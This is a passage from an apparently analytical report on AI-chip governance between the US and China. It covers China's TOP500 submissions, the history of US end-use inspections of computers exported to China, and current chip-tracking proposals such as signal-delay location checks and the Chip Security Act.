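| CTyun HPC, 2026 | Hygon and MetaX | Yes |

The Sugon case fits this explanation. *High Performance Computing for Geospatial Applications* (2019) reports that the company planned to show a world-class machine at a supercomputing conference but held back. At the time, Sugon could still lose access to American technology. By 2026 Hygon had been on the Entity List for seven years, so a cloud company risked little by listing a machine that used Hygon processors.

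OceanLight's processors are a Chinese design, like TaihuLight's, so its absence fits the rule only if Dongarra was right about TSMC. The April 2026 paper used both LineShine and CNIS, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, and called both machines exascale, but only LineShine entered the rankings. CNIS may contain foreign parts. It also has about 45,000 accelerators, which make it better suited to AI than LineShine, and that could be a separate reason to keep it off the list.

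The Shenzhen centre also had less to lose from disclosure than it would have had a decade earlier, because it had already been on the Entity List for two years when work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023. Using domestic chips reduced the risk of disclosure but did not remove it. The LX2 uses technology licensed from the British company Arm, and Soha quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who responded to the result by calling for tighter controls on exports and production of ordinary processors for China. Arm said that it complied with the existing rules.

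Prestige is the main rival explanation. Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) notes that people sometimes treat the list as a measure of a nation's technological prowess. Addison Snell, head of the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters he was surprised "that they submitted it and want recognition for it", but not by the machine's rank. Goodrich thought China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless. Chinese state media drew a similar lesson with more pride. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) presented the November result as further proof of China's lead in supercomputing.

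But prestige can't explain the years of silence. In 2021 the leader was Japan's Fugaku, at 0.442 exaflops. OceanLight could have beaten it running at a third of its own theoretical peak, so China passed up an easy win. Most plausibly, China entered in 2026 for prestige, and Chinese chips made it safe enough to do so. The reported lack of state funding may also have removed a formal obstacle. This is still a guess based on one flagship machine. The supplier explanation will look much stronger if more large machines with Chinese chips appear in the next few editions, and the prestige explanation will look stronger if China enters only machines that can win.

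### Why the list says little about AI

LineShine is also unusually easy for China to disclose because it isn't built primarily for AI. It has no separate accelerators, so a registry restricted to AI chips might not include it. On a test of mixed-precision arithmetic, which is closer to AI work, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Dongarra's report puts its theoretical peak at 16-bit precision at about 11 exaflops, equivalent to roughly 11,000 H100s.

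Most American AI clusters are also missing from the list. Reuters cites a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which found that xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Goodrich estimated that LineShine would fall out of the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their systems. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the organisers acknowledging that five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It adds that the two largest AI sites together hold about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, around a hundred times LineShine's capacity or more.

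These companies stay off the list for commercial reasons, not because of sanctions. A Linpack run would take a cluster out of paid service for hours to measure 64-bit arithmetic that their customers rarely need, and the result would show competitors how much capacity they had. The US government, by contrast, publishes the speed, core count and power draw of the computer it uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. A voluntary register would have trouble getting entries from American companies as well as from Chinese national centres.

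## American inspections of computers exported to China

Since 1998, American officials have visited companies and institutes in China to check whether computers and chip-making machines from the United States are where they should be and are being used as the buyers promised. These visits are the closest precedent for the inspections that a shared registry would need. A company that turned the inspectors away risked losing its American supplies, whereas Chinese supercomputing centres could leave the TOP500 with little consequence.

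The US Commerce Department calls these inspections end-use checks. Officials may do them before granting an export licence, to make sure the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to find the goods and ask how the buyer is using them.

### Supercomputers sold under supervision

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949. Members could veto one another's sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc and China. The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, part of a congressional inquiry in the late 1990s, records that from 1981 the members let China buy better technology than the Soviet Union could. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989, the members stopped relaxing the rules for China.

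Western governments allowed the export of a few powerful computers on condition that outsiders could monitor their use. In the early 1970s Britain sold two large ICL computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov, under safeguards that gave Western staff access to the machines. In the late 1980s the United States sold India a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, after refusing it a faster model, and restricted who could use it and for what.

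American regulations eventually listed standard safeguards. The buyer posted guards and supervised the computer around the clock. Security staff issued passwords, decided who could use the machine and read the usage logs every day. They could stop a running program and examine its output. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the buyer signed a Security Safeguard Plan containing the measures the Commerce Department required. Sometimes the importing country's authorities also certified the plan.

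These logs recorded use, the most detailed of the four levels of registry entry. But the people who kept them worked for the buyer, and American officials had to take their word unless they could visit.

China bought large American computers, including Control Data machines that the Ford administration approved for oil exploration in 1976 and a Cray that the Clinton administration approved for the Chinese weather service in 1993. But until June 1998, GAO reports, Chinese policy did not permit checks after delivery, so the US government had no agreed way to inspect the computers and verify that buyers were using them as promised.

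### Congress demands visits

In 1996 the Clinton administration stopped requiring licences for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian users and left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian. The following year, several computers went without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* explains that such exports raise concern because commercial computers of this kind can also simulate nuclear tests or support military command and control.

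Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before they shipped a high-performance computer to China, Russia, India or other countries of concern. Commerce had to check every such computer after delivery. The law applied to computers above a threshold of 2 billion theoretical operations a second. A single H100 chip performs about 500,000 times as many, though at lower precision.

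Officials then had ten days to object to each sale. From February 1998 to March 1999 they let 828 of 938 proposed exports go ahead without a licence and demanded licence applications for 101. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 39 sales to China, 29 of them to telecommunications users that it believed had close ties to the military. The agency knew who would own these computers but could not tell from that alone whether the use would be civilian, and officials reading a registry would face the same problem.

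Congress had ordered inspections of computers exported to China, but China did not allow them. In June 1998, the month of President Clinton's summit in Beijing, the US Commerce Department and China's trade ministry agreed on a memorandum about inspections. The department's Bureau of Export Administration later said reaching an agreement had taken more than 15 years.

The memorandum did not give Commerce access to many of the computers. Exporters sent 390 to the countries of concern in the law's first year. Commerce had completed checks on 104 of them, and 187 of the remaining 286 were in China. Commerce thought it futile to ask to see many of these because they had arrived before the memorandum or lacked the end-user certificates it required.

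The congressional inquiry's chapter *Concerns Over High Performance Computer* reports that the US government had by then checked only one high-performance computer in China. In 2000 the Bureau announced its 100th end-use check there, and most of the checks had been of high-performance computers. China's cooperation had increased quickly after the ministry accepted a procedure, but the Bureau's head of enforcement said the arrangement still needed improvement.

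### From application to visit

A check begins with paperwork, well before anyone travels. The main steps under the arrangements with China are as follows.

1. The Chinese buyer asks the Ministry of Commerce, successor to the trade ministry, for an End-User Statement. According to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, American licence applications generally need one when the controlled goods are worth more than $50,000.
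2. The American exporter applies for a licence. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the application. They can request a visit before deciding, or approve the sale on condition that Commerce checks the goods later.
3. After delivery, Commerce chooses which buyers to visit. It considers the buyer, the quantity and how sensitive the goods are.
4. American officials arrange the visit with the ministry, usually through the export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing. The ministry sets the protocols and can limit how many visits take place.
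5. The officials go to the site, look for the goods or for records of what happened to them, and question the company.

Under the guidelines GAO described in 1999, inspectors had to note a computer's serial number, its full address if it had moved, and any upgrade. They also had to find out who could use the machine remotely and why. They looked for signs of military ownership, including security that seemed too strict for a commercial site. The resulting record resembles a registry entry for an individual chip, plus some information about use.

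The officials rate a check favourable if the goods are at the right address and their use matches the licence, and unfavourable if they find a discrepancy. They rate it inconclusive if they cannot finish it, for instance because the company refuses entry or the serial numbers do not match.

### How much a visit can show

A favourable rating was often weaker evidence than it seemed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined 428 checks that Commerce completed in eight countries of concern, including China, during fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Officials rated 82% of them favourable but had not seen the goods in 62 of those cases. In about a quarter of all 428 checks, they visited only the importer, which might have resold the goods.

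Checking how a computer was used was harder than checking where it was. The auditors visited or spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and nine said the officials had never raised the licence conditions with them. Only five had a copy of the conditions. Most agents who answered a survey had received no training in electronics or telecommunications, although these and a few other fields in which training was lacking accounted for 89% of the checks.

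Expert inspectors could do better. In February 2003, engineers from Commerce and the Defense Department spent a day studying a type of chip-making tool before inspecting one in China. They concluded that the company had complied with its licence. But a chip-making tool is a large machine with a narrow purpose, whereas an AI chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Inspecting the chip would reveal very little about its use without logs or technical monitoring.

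The 428 checks covered about 6% of the 7,680 licences that Commerce approved for countries of concern. China received 2,644 of those licences. A small sample can still reveal missing chips. If 2% of the chips on a list were missing, inspectors who looked for 150 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98^150). But they must be able to choose any chip and see it promptly. GAO reported that China limited the number of checks each year, while Russia and Hong Kong did not require notice of a check.

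Unfavourable checks also had modest consequences. Commerce put 53 companies worldwide on an internal watch list after such checks, but they could still obtain licences. Officials told the auditors that no closed enforcement case had begun with a check.

### The 2004 Understanding

China agreed to broader access in April 2004, after years of obstruction, according to the State Department's news service, the Washington File (*China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004). Kenneth Juster, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, had just signed the agreement in Beijing when he spoke in May (Odessey, *Export Controls Aimed at China Facing Administration Opposition*, 2004). He said that it allowed more than 20 high-priority inspections and that companies that passed could receive more licensed exports.

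In October, Juster said that countries could expect more flexible licensing if they gave American officials the necessary access, but not if they denied it or made it excessively difficult. By then his teams were visiting Chinese sites on the agreed schedule, without resistance, and had found no diversions.

This is the best evidence in the history of the checks that Beijing will give inspectors access in exchange for something it wants. China was then expanding its chip industry and relied on American, European and Japanese equipment for its most advanced factories. The absence of reported diversions is less informative, because the ministry knew which sites the Americans would see and when.

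The agreement, called the End-Use Visit Understanding, is classified. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) says that the agreement established protocols and raised the number of checks, but that checks on chip-making equipment in China remained limited. The Commerce Department approved 1,466 licences to export such equipment and materials to China between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, and promised a check after delivery for 903 of them.

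The auditors knew how many of those checks took place, but Commerce forbade them to publish the number. It argued that the figures would show smugglers which countries and goods it was watching most closely. A registry office that published which entries it had verified would help potential cheats in the same way.

### A dispute over pre-approved buyers

In June 2007 the Commerce Department tried to simplify the exchange of inspection access for trade through its validated end-user programme. It could approve a company in China once and then let American suppliers ship certain goods to it without individual licences. In return the company had to keep records, use the goods only for civilian purposes and accept on-site reviews by American officials. Commerce approved the first five companies in October 2007. Three of them, Applied Materials China, SMIC and Hua Hong NEC, could receive chip-making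 equipment or materials.

The companies had promised visits, but that same month China's Ministry of Commerce prohibited companies in China from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. It also asked Washington not to approve any more companies until the two governments agreed on how the reviews would work. The ministry would accept visits under the 2004 Understanding or a new agreement, but not under a private arrangement between a company and a foreign government.

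The Commerce Department pointed out that none of the five was simply a Chinese company. Two were subsidiaries of American firms, two were joint ventures, and SMIC was listed in New York and Hong Kong. Foreign ownership evidently did not put a site beyond the ministry's control. An American cloud company that volunteered its data centre in China for a registry could expect the same treatment.

As a stopgap, Commerce asked the companies in April 2008 to obtain End-User Statements so it could visit them under the 2004 Understanding. This brought back some of the paperwork the programme was supposed to remove, and some suppliers preferred to keep using ordinary licences. By June 2008, only one of the three chip companies had received anything through the programme. Commerce requested one on-site review, then agreed with the ministry to postpone it while they negotiated.

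GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until Commerce had an agreement and a procedure for reviews. Commerce replied that the 2004 Understanding already covered reviews and that it would adapt its general procedures to each company. But when the auditors visited Beijing in March 2008, Commerce's export control officer there did not know how a review was supposed to work, so the delay was partly the US government's fault. The two governments settled terms in 2009 and the programme continued.

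### Penalties for refusing visits

From 2022 Washington relied more openly on threats, mainly through the Unverified List, a public list of foreign organisations whose reliability the Commerce Department has been unable to confirm. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed company, and they must obtain a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. Being listed is not an accusation of wrongdoing, but many suppliers would rather avoid the extra requirements.

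American officials had complained that Beijing was delaying checks. On 7 October 2022, the day it announced sweeping controls on AI chips, Commerce set a timetable for cases in which a foreign government prevented a check. If the check had not taken place within 60 days of the request, Commerce would move to put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it would move to transfer the company to the Entity List, which carries much heavier restrictions. A company willing to be inspected could therefore lose American supplies because its government refused to schedule a visit.

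China began to cooperate within weeks. In December 2022, Commerce removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after completing checks on them. On the same day, it moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks, which showed that it would enforce the second deadline.

In August 2023 Commerce removed another 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List, saying it had been able to verify them. The announcement came days before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing, and China's Ministry of Commerce welcomed it. The timing suggests that diplomacy influenced the decision, or at least when Commerce announced it, though the checks were not necessarily a formality. The dispute continued, and in December 2023 Commerce added 13 more Chinese companies to the list.

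The policy gave Beijing a reason to schedule visits. It also confirmed one of the fears that would make Beijing wary of a registry, because a list that began as a record of what Washington did not know had become a step towards sanctions.

### What access buys now

Checks remain part of American policy in 2025 and 2026. The International Trade Administration's guide for exporters to China, which covers rules issued as late as December 2024, describes visits before and after export and states that a company may go on either list if Commerce cannot complete one. The guide names Beijing as a post for export control officers but gives no figure for visits in China, so it gives little indication of how much checking now takes place.

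The pre-approval programme still formally exists, but it has lost its most important members. In August 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew pre-approval from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, effective at the end of the year, and later gave them annual licences instead. Both South Korean companies had long supplied information to Washington and still lost their standing permission, so a Chinese company has little reason to expect that openness would secure permanent access to American technology.

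Chinese companies could once get better computers by accepting American inspections, but this bargain is weakest for the most powerful AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has generally withheld the best AI chips from China even when buyers would accept inspections, although it has since allowed some sales of less advanced ones under separate conditions. Admitting inspectors can still help China protect companies that need other American goods, such as factory equipment, laboratory instruments and older chips, but this incentive shrinks as those companies find domestic suppliers.

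The chips that now matter most to a registry are also largely outside the inspection system. Huawei's Ascend chips have no American exporter. A company with smuggled Nvidia chips will not have asked the ministry for an honest End-User Statement, and inspectors are unlikely to find the chips by visiting the addresses on export licences. Nvidia chips that entered China legally before the rules tightened are easier to trace. American policy allows checks on goods shipped without a licence, but the 2004 Understanding required End-User Statements, which sales without a licence would often lack.

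### One-way visits and a mutual registry

A shared registry would have a different purpose from these checks, but it could use some of the same arrangements. The checks show that a Chinese ministry can coordinate visits to private companies and that inspectors can match serial numbers at commercial sites. They also show that arguments about procedure can delay a visit for months after both sides have accepted it in principle.

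| | End-use checks in China | A shared registry |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Goods under American export rules | AI chips in both countries, whoever made them |
| Source of the list | Exporters' and buyers' paperwork | Declarations from both governments or their companies |
| Hosts of the visits | Companies in China | Companies in both countries |
| Reward for access | Easier purchases of American goods | The rival's information, and perhaps limits on its AI work |
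| Response to refusal | Washington restricts the company's supplies | The other government can withhold its own information |

An end-use check starts from a sale that the United States already knows about, and the inspectors only have to confirm that one item is still at its documented location. Even a perfect record of end-use checks would provide no evidence about an undeclared Ascend cluster, which registry inspectors would also have to find.

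A shared registry would also change the distribution of risk. In exchange for inspecting exported computers in China, Washington offered export licences, which it could grant to one company and refuse to another. It gave up no information about American computers, and no Chinese officials inspected machines in American laboratories. Inspections under nuclear treaties, by contrast, have required each side to host the other. If Beijing insisted on the same terms for AI chips, Washington would need a legal basis for sending Chinese inspectors into privately owned data centres, and companies such as Microsoft or Google would have to let them in.

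Beijing might still prefer a mutual arrangement. In 2007 its ministry objected to foreign officials dealing directly with companies on Chinese soil but offered to host the same visits under an agreement between governments. This suggests that Beijing can care as much about who authorises an inspection, and on what terms, as about what the inspectors see. It is still unclear what Washington could offer in return if it continues to withhold its best chips.

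## Tracking AI chips to enforce export controls

American inspectors in China checked computers that a known buyer had ordered under licence. Officials have had a harder task since October 2022, when the United States stopped selling its best AI chips to China, because many of the chips they want to find first went legally to buyers in other countries. They now want ways to track AI chips after export, and one proposal includes a register of serial numbers and owners. Beijing has therefore encountered chip tracking as a way to keep chips out of China, not as part of an international agreement.

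### Where the demand came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the October 2022 rules. BIS said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture those "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that fell just below the limits, and BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover them. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. This left companies in countries such as Singapore free to buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers, as Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* explains.

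Once a chip reached such a country, Washington could easily lose track of it. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server makers and a few big distributors to a large number of small resellers. Under American law, Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows the reseller plans to divert the chips. Senator Mike Rounds's office, quoted in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

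### What BIS could do within a year

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) give the most practical account of the options in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They looked for measures that could start within about a year and rated how reliably each would catch smugglers, front companies and state-linked buyers. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

| Measure | How it works | Rating | Main weakness |
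|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The seller investigates who owns the buyer and searches sanctions lists | Medium | Front companies hide owners, and the check ends with the sale |
| Document tracing | An auditor follows a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Smugglers forge papers |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors match serial numbers with official records | High | Visits are expensive, and owners can stage them |
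| Live video | Fixed cameras or staff with a camera show an auditor the racks | Medium | An owner can substitute AI-generated video |
| Return requests | An owner must send in a randomly chosen chip within 24 to 48 hours | High | An owner can move the serial number to another chip |
| Signal delay | A server at a known place times the chip's reply to a message | High | Chips in transit or storage cannot reply |
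| Cloud audits | An auditor adds up the computing power sold to each customer | Medium | Customers can divide their work among several clouds |

In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send chips to China. They allege that the group filled a site with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers to pass an inspection, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to confirm that the machines run.

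Measuring signal delay avoids this problem because a dummy cannot send a valid reply. Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to sign a reply and prove its identity. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip must be within 100 × *t* kilometres. If a server in Singapore receives a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

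A slow answer is harder to interpret because the chip may have moved or the internet connection may be poor. If the checker allows for poor connections by accepting any answer under 30 milliseconds, a smuggler with a fast private cable could pass the check with a chip in Shenzhen. Someone who took control of the Singapore server could also falsify its measurements. More servers near high-risk countries would allow stricter time limits.

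The method is cheap for its makers to develop and run. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Spread over a million exported chips, the higher server estimate comes to $12.50 per chip per year. A rough version has worked on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version.

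Return requests would depend on a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners, kept by BIS. BIS would pick chips at random and have their owners send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056. They also think the registry could help spot contradictions between companies' reports. But foreign governments and resellers would have to cooperate for the registry to cover chips resold abroad.

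BIS already receives data on quantities and buyers from licence applications and export filings. These records show cumulative shipments, but not which chips are at a site today. BIS also lacks the staff to visit sites often. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not pay for enough staff, and they propose that exporters and private auditors do much of the checking. The United States has no system for accrediting such auditors.

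### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The department could choose periodic audits or inventories and never require signal-delay checks. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the text does not require surprise inspections, so "periodic" visits would give owners time to move things.

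In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. But on 30 November the company announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for American government audits.

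By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law, but the defence bill has passed every year for half a century and the text had changed little. Leaders had also agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

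### The H20 dispute

The Chip Security Act first caused trouble for Nvidia in China less than three months after it was introduced. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market, which it had blocked in April. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

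Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such thing. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a longer published reply that chips should never have a hidden shut-off function because hackers could use it too. Nobody has published evidence that the H20 could report its position or be disabled remotely. But that same month Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted to China, which hurt Nvidia's case.

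The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) describes an unusual agreement that let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell AI chips in China if the US government received 15% of the proceeds. Within days of the agreement, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government-related work. In September, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

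China's security complaint also served its goal of getting Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, and the two motives are hard to separate. If an H20 sold legally to China had reported only that it was in the country, it would not have revealed any smuggling. But a more precise location could have revealed that a military institute was using the chip, and a shut-off function would have given Washington power over a Chinese company's business. Any registry that relied on American chips to report on themselves would carry these risks.

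Customers know when they install Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's later tracking software, and installation was optional when Nvidia introduced it. The software therefore doesn't prove that Nvidia's denial was false. But a Chinese official who suspected in 2025 that optional tracking would become compulsory now has some evidence for that suspicion.

### The H200: permission without many deliveries

In a December 2025 post quoted in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, with "$25%" of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. Under terms BIS set out in January 2026, it would consider licences case by case for chips below limits on speed and memory bandwidth, instead of normally refusing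 them. Sales to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, buyers could not put the chips to military use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before shipment.

Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, doubted that BIS could verify where the chips went or how they were used. His criticism appears in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis by two Shanghai scholars.

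Sales of H200 chips to China needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had told import agents that H200s were not allowed into the country. Beijing later let selected companies buy some, but it kept pressing them to use Chinese chips, and H200 shipments were still minimal in July. The American terms probably didn't help, because they required chips made in Taiwan to pass through an American laboratory on their way to China. China's internet regulator had raised the possibility of back doors a few months before.

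A registry compiled from export licences would probably include many chips that China never received. Citing licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Head Topics reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Even at half the launch price of an H100, that many chips would cost about $15 billion. Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips to the region came to $2.4 billion in the three months to October, according to Eastland, and by November the company said it had stopped selling licensed H200s. One quarter's sales are not enough to determine how many approved chips were delivered over the whole year.

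### Rented chips abroad

Location checks do not help when a Chinese company rents time on a chip in Malaysia or Singapore, because the chip is where its owner says it is. The Fudan scholars make this point against the Chip Security Act. Before November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7% (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026).

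On 16 November BIS released a rule to close this route, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides too much computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 at 16-bit precision has a value of about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s.

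At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s could complete about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training runs to 10^24 operations, so a rental too small to need an American licence could still break such an agreement. The limit applies to one data centre, or to several linked ones that share work. A customer that stayed below the limit at each of several unconnected companies would be hard to catch unless the companies compared records, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

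BIS also began requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than most countries to be used for diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exemption requires monthly reporting. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that the data-centre rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

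This gives suppliers a strong reason to collect information about use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how each foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If a centre refuses to provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Private companies will therefore build up files on who uses AI chips abroad, particularly Chinese users.

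At the same time, BIS's November rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including a scheme that had been closer to a registry. Under that scheme, data centres could gain approved status if they kept inventories of their chips and reported on them twice a year.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is open to question. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and had asked Congress for authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act's remote-access provisions might settle the question.

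Events at Nvidia partly explain the timing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, wrote on X that the controversy had driven the new rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Huang's return gave lawmakers of both parties another reason to press for the export bills.

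China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 17 November that the measures broke understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", in a statement carried by Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Washington went further the following week, blacklisting the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. Officials had investigated Megaspeed for possibly diverting chips to China.

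Other governments are becoming involved too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. That would give Malaysia a partial registry, with information that both Washington and Beijing would like to have.

### Whether American tracking could lead to a shared registry

Supporters argue that the controls fail without tracking. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has called smuggling a major threat to national security, and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites federal charges over billions of dollars' worth of chips. By comparison, a few million dollars a year for servers is a small expense. Even imperfect tracking helps, because each extra deception costs smugglers money and makes them more likely to be caught.

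Avellar and Grunewald's second argument is that export enforcement offers a chance to test methods that later agreements may need. They expect that governments may need to coordinate safety measures as AI becomes more dangerous. No government has yet run signal-delay checks on a large stock of chips that some of the owners want to hide. Using the checks to enforce export controls would show engineers how often they raise false alarms and how people cheat them, before two rivals had to rely on the technique. The United States can also begin in third countries without waiting for China to agree.

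The Cairo Review essay makes the opposing case most directly. It says that American thinking about compute began with the misuse of AI in general and then focused on China, and that this policy has blocked an international safety regime, which cannot work without Chinese companies and officials. The Fudan scholars criticise a draft BIS rule, withdrawn in March 2026, that would probably have required foreign buyers of more than 1,000 top Nvidia chips to disclose their customers and even the design of their models. They call this largely "one-way transparency" and compare foreign data centres under such supervision to American enclaves.

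Washington has also made it legally risky to admit to owning Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A truthful registry entry for an Ascend cluster could therefore be used as evidence against its owner. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law, Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports. A company with Ascend chips could face legal trouble in the United States for using them and in China for helping to enforce the American rules. Companies could not safely contribute to a registry unless both governments promised not to use the entries against them.

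The critics are right that Beijing will not join a registry that BIS runs and uses for blacklisting. The tracking work may still be useful, because the method of timing signals does not depend on BIS and the two governments could run the servers together. But the longer BIS uses tracking data only to deny chips to China, the harder it will be to persuade Beijing that a shared registry would be different.

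### Chinese supply beyond American records

Critics also say that the controls speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that American tracking cannot reach. The Cairo Review essay cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as now more or less accepting that they have. The day after the November rule came out, shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9%, while shares in Chinese AI developers fell. These moves reflect what investors expected Chinese companies to buy, but they don't measure how many more chips SMIC can make.

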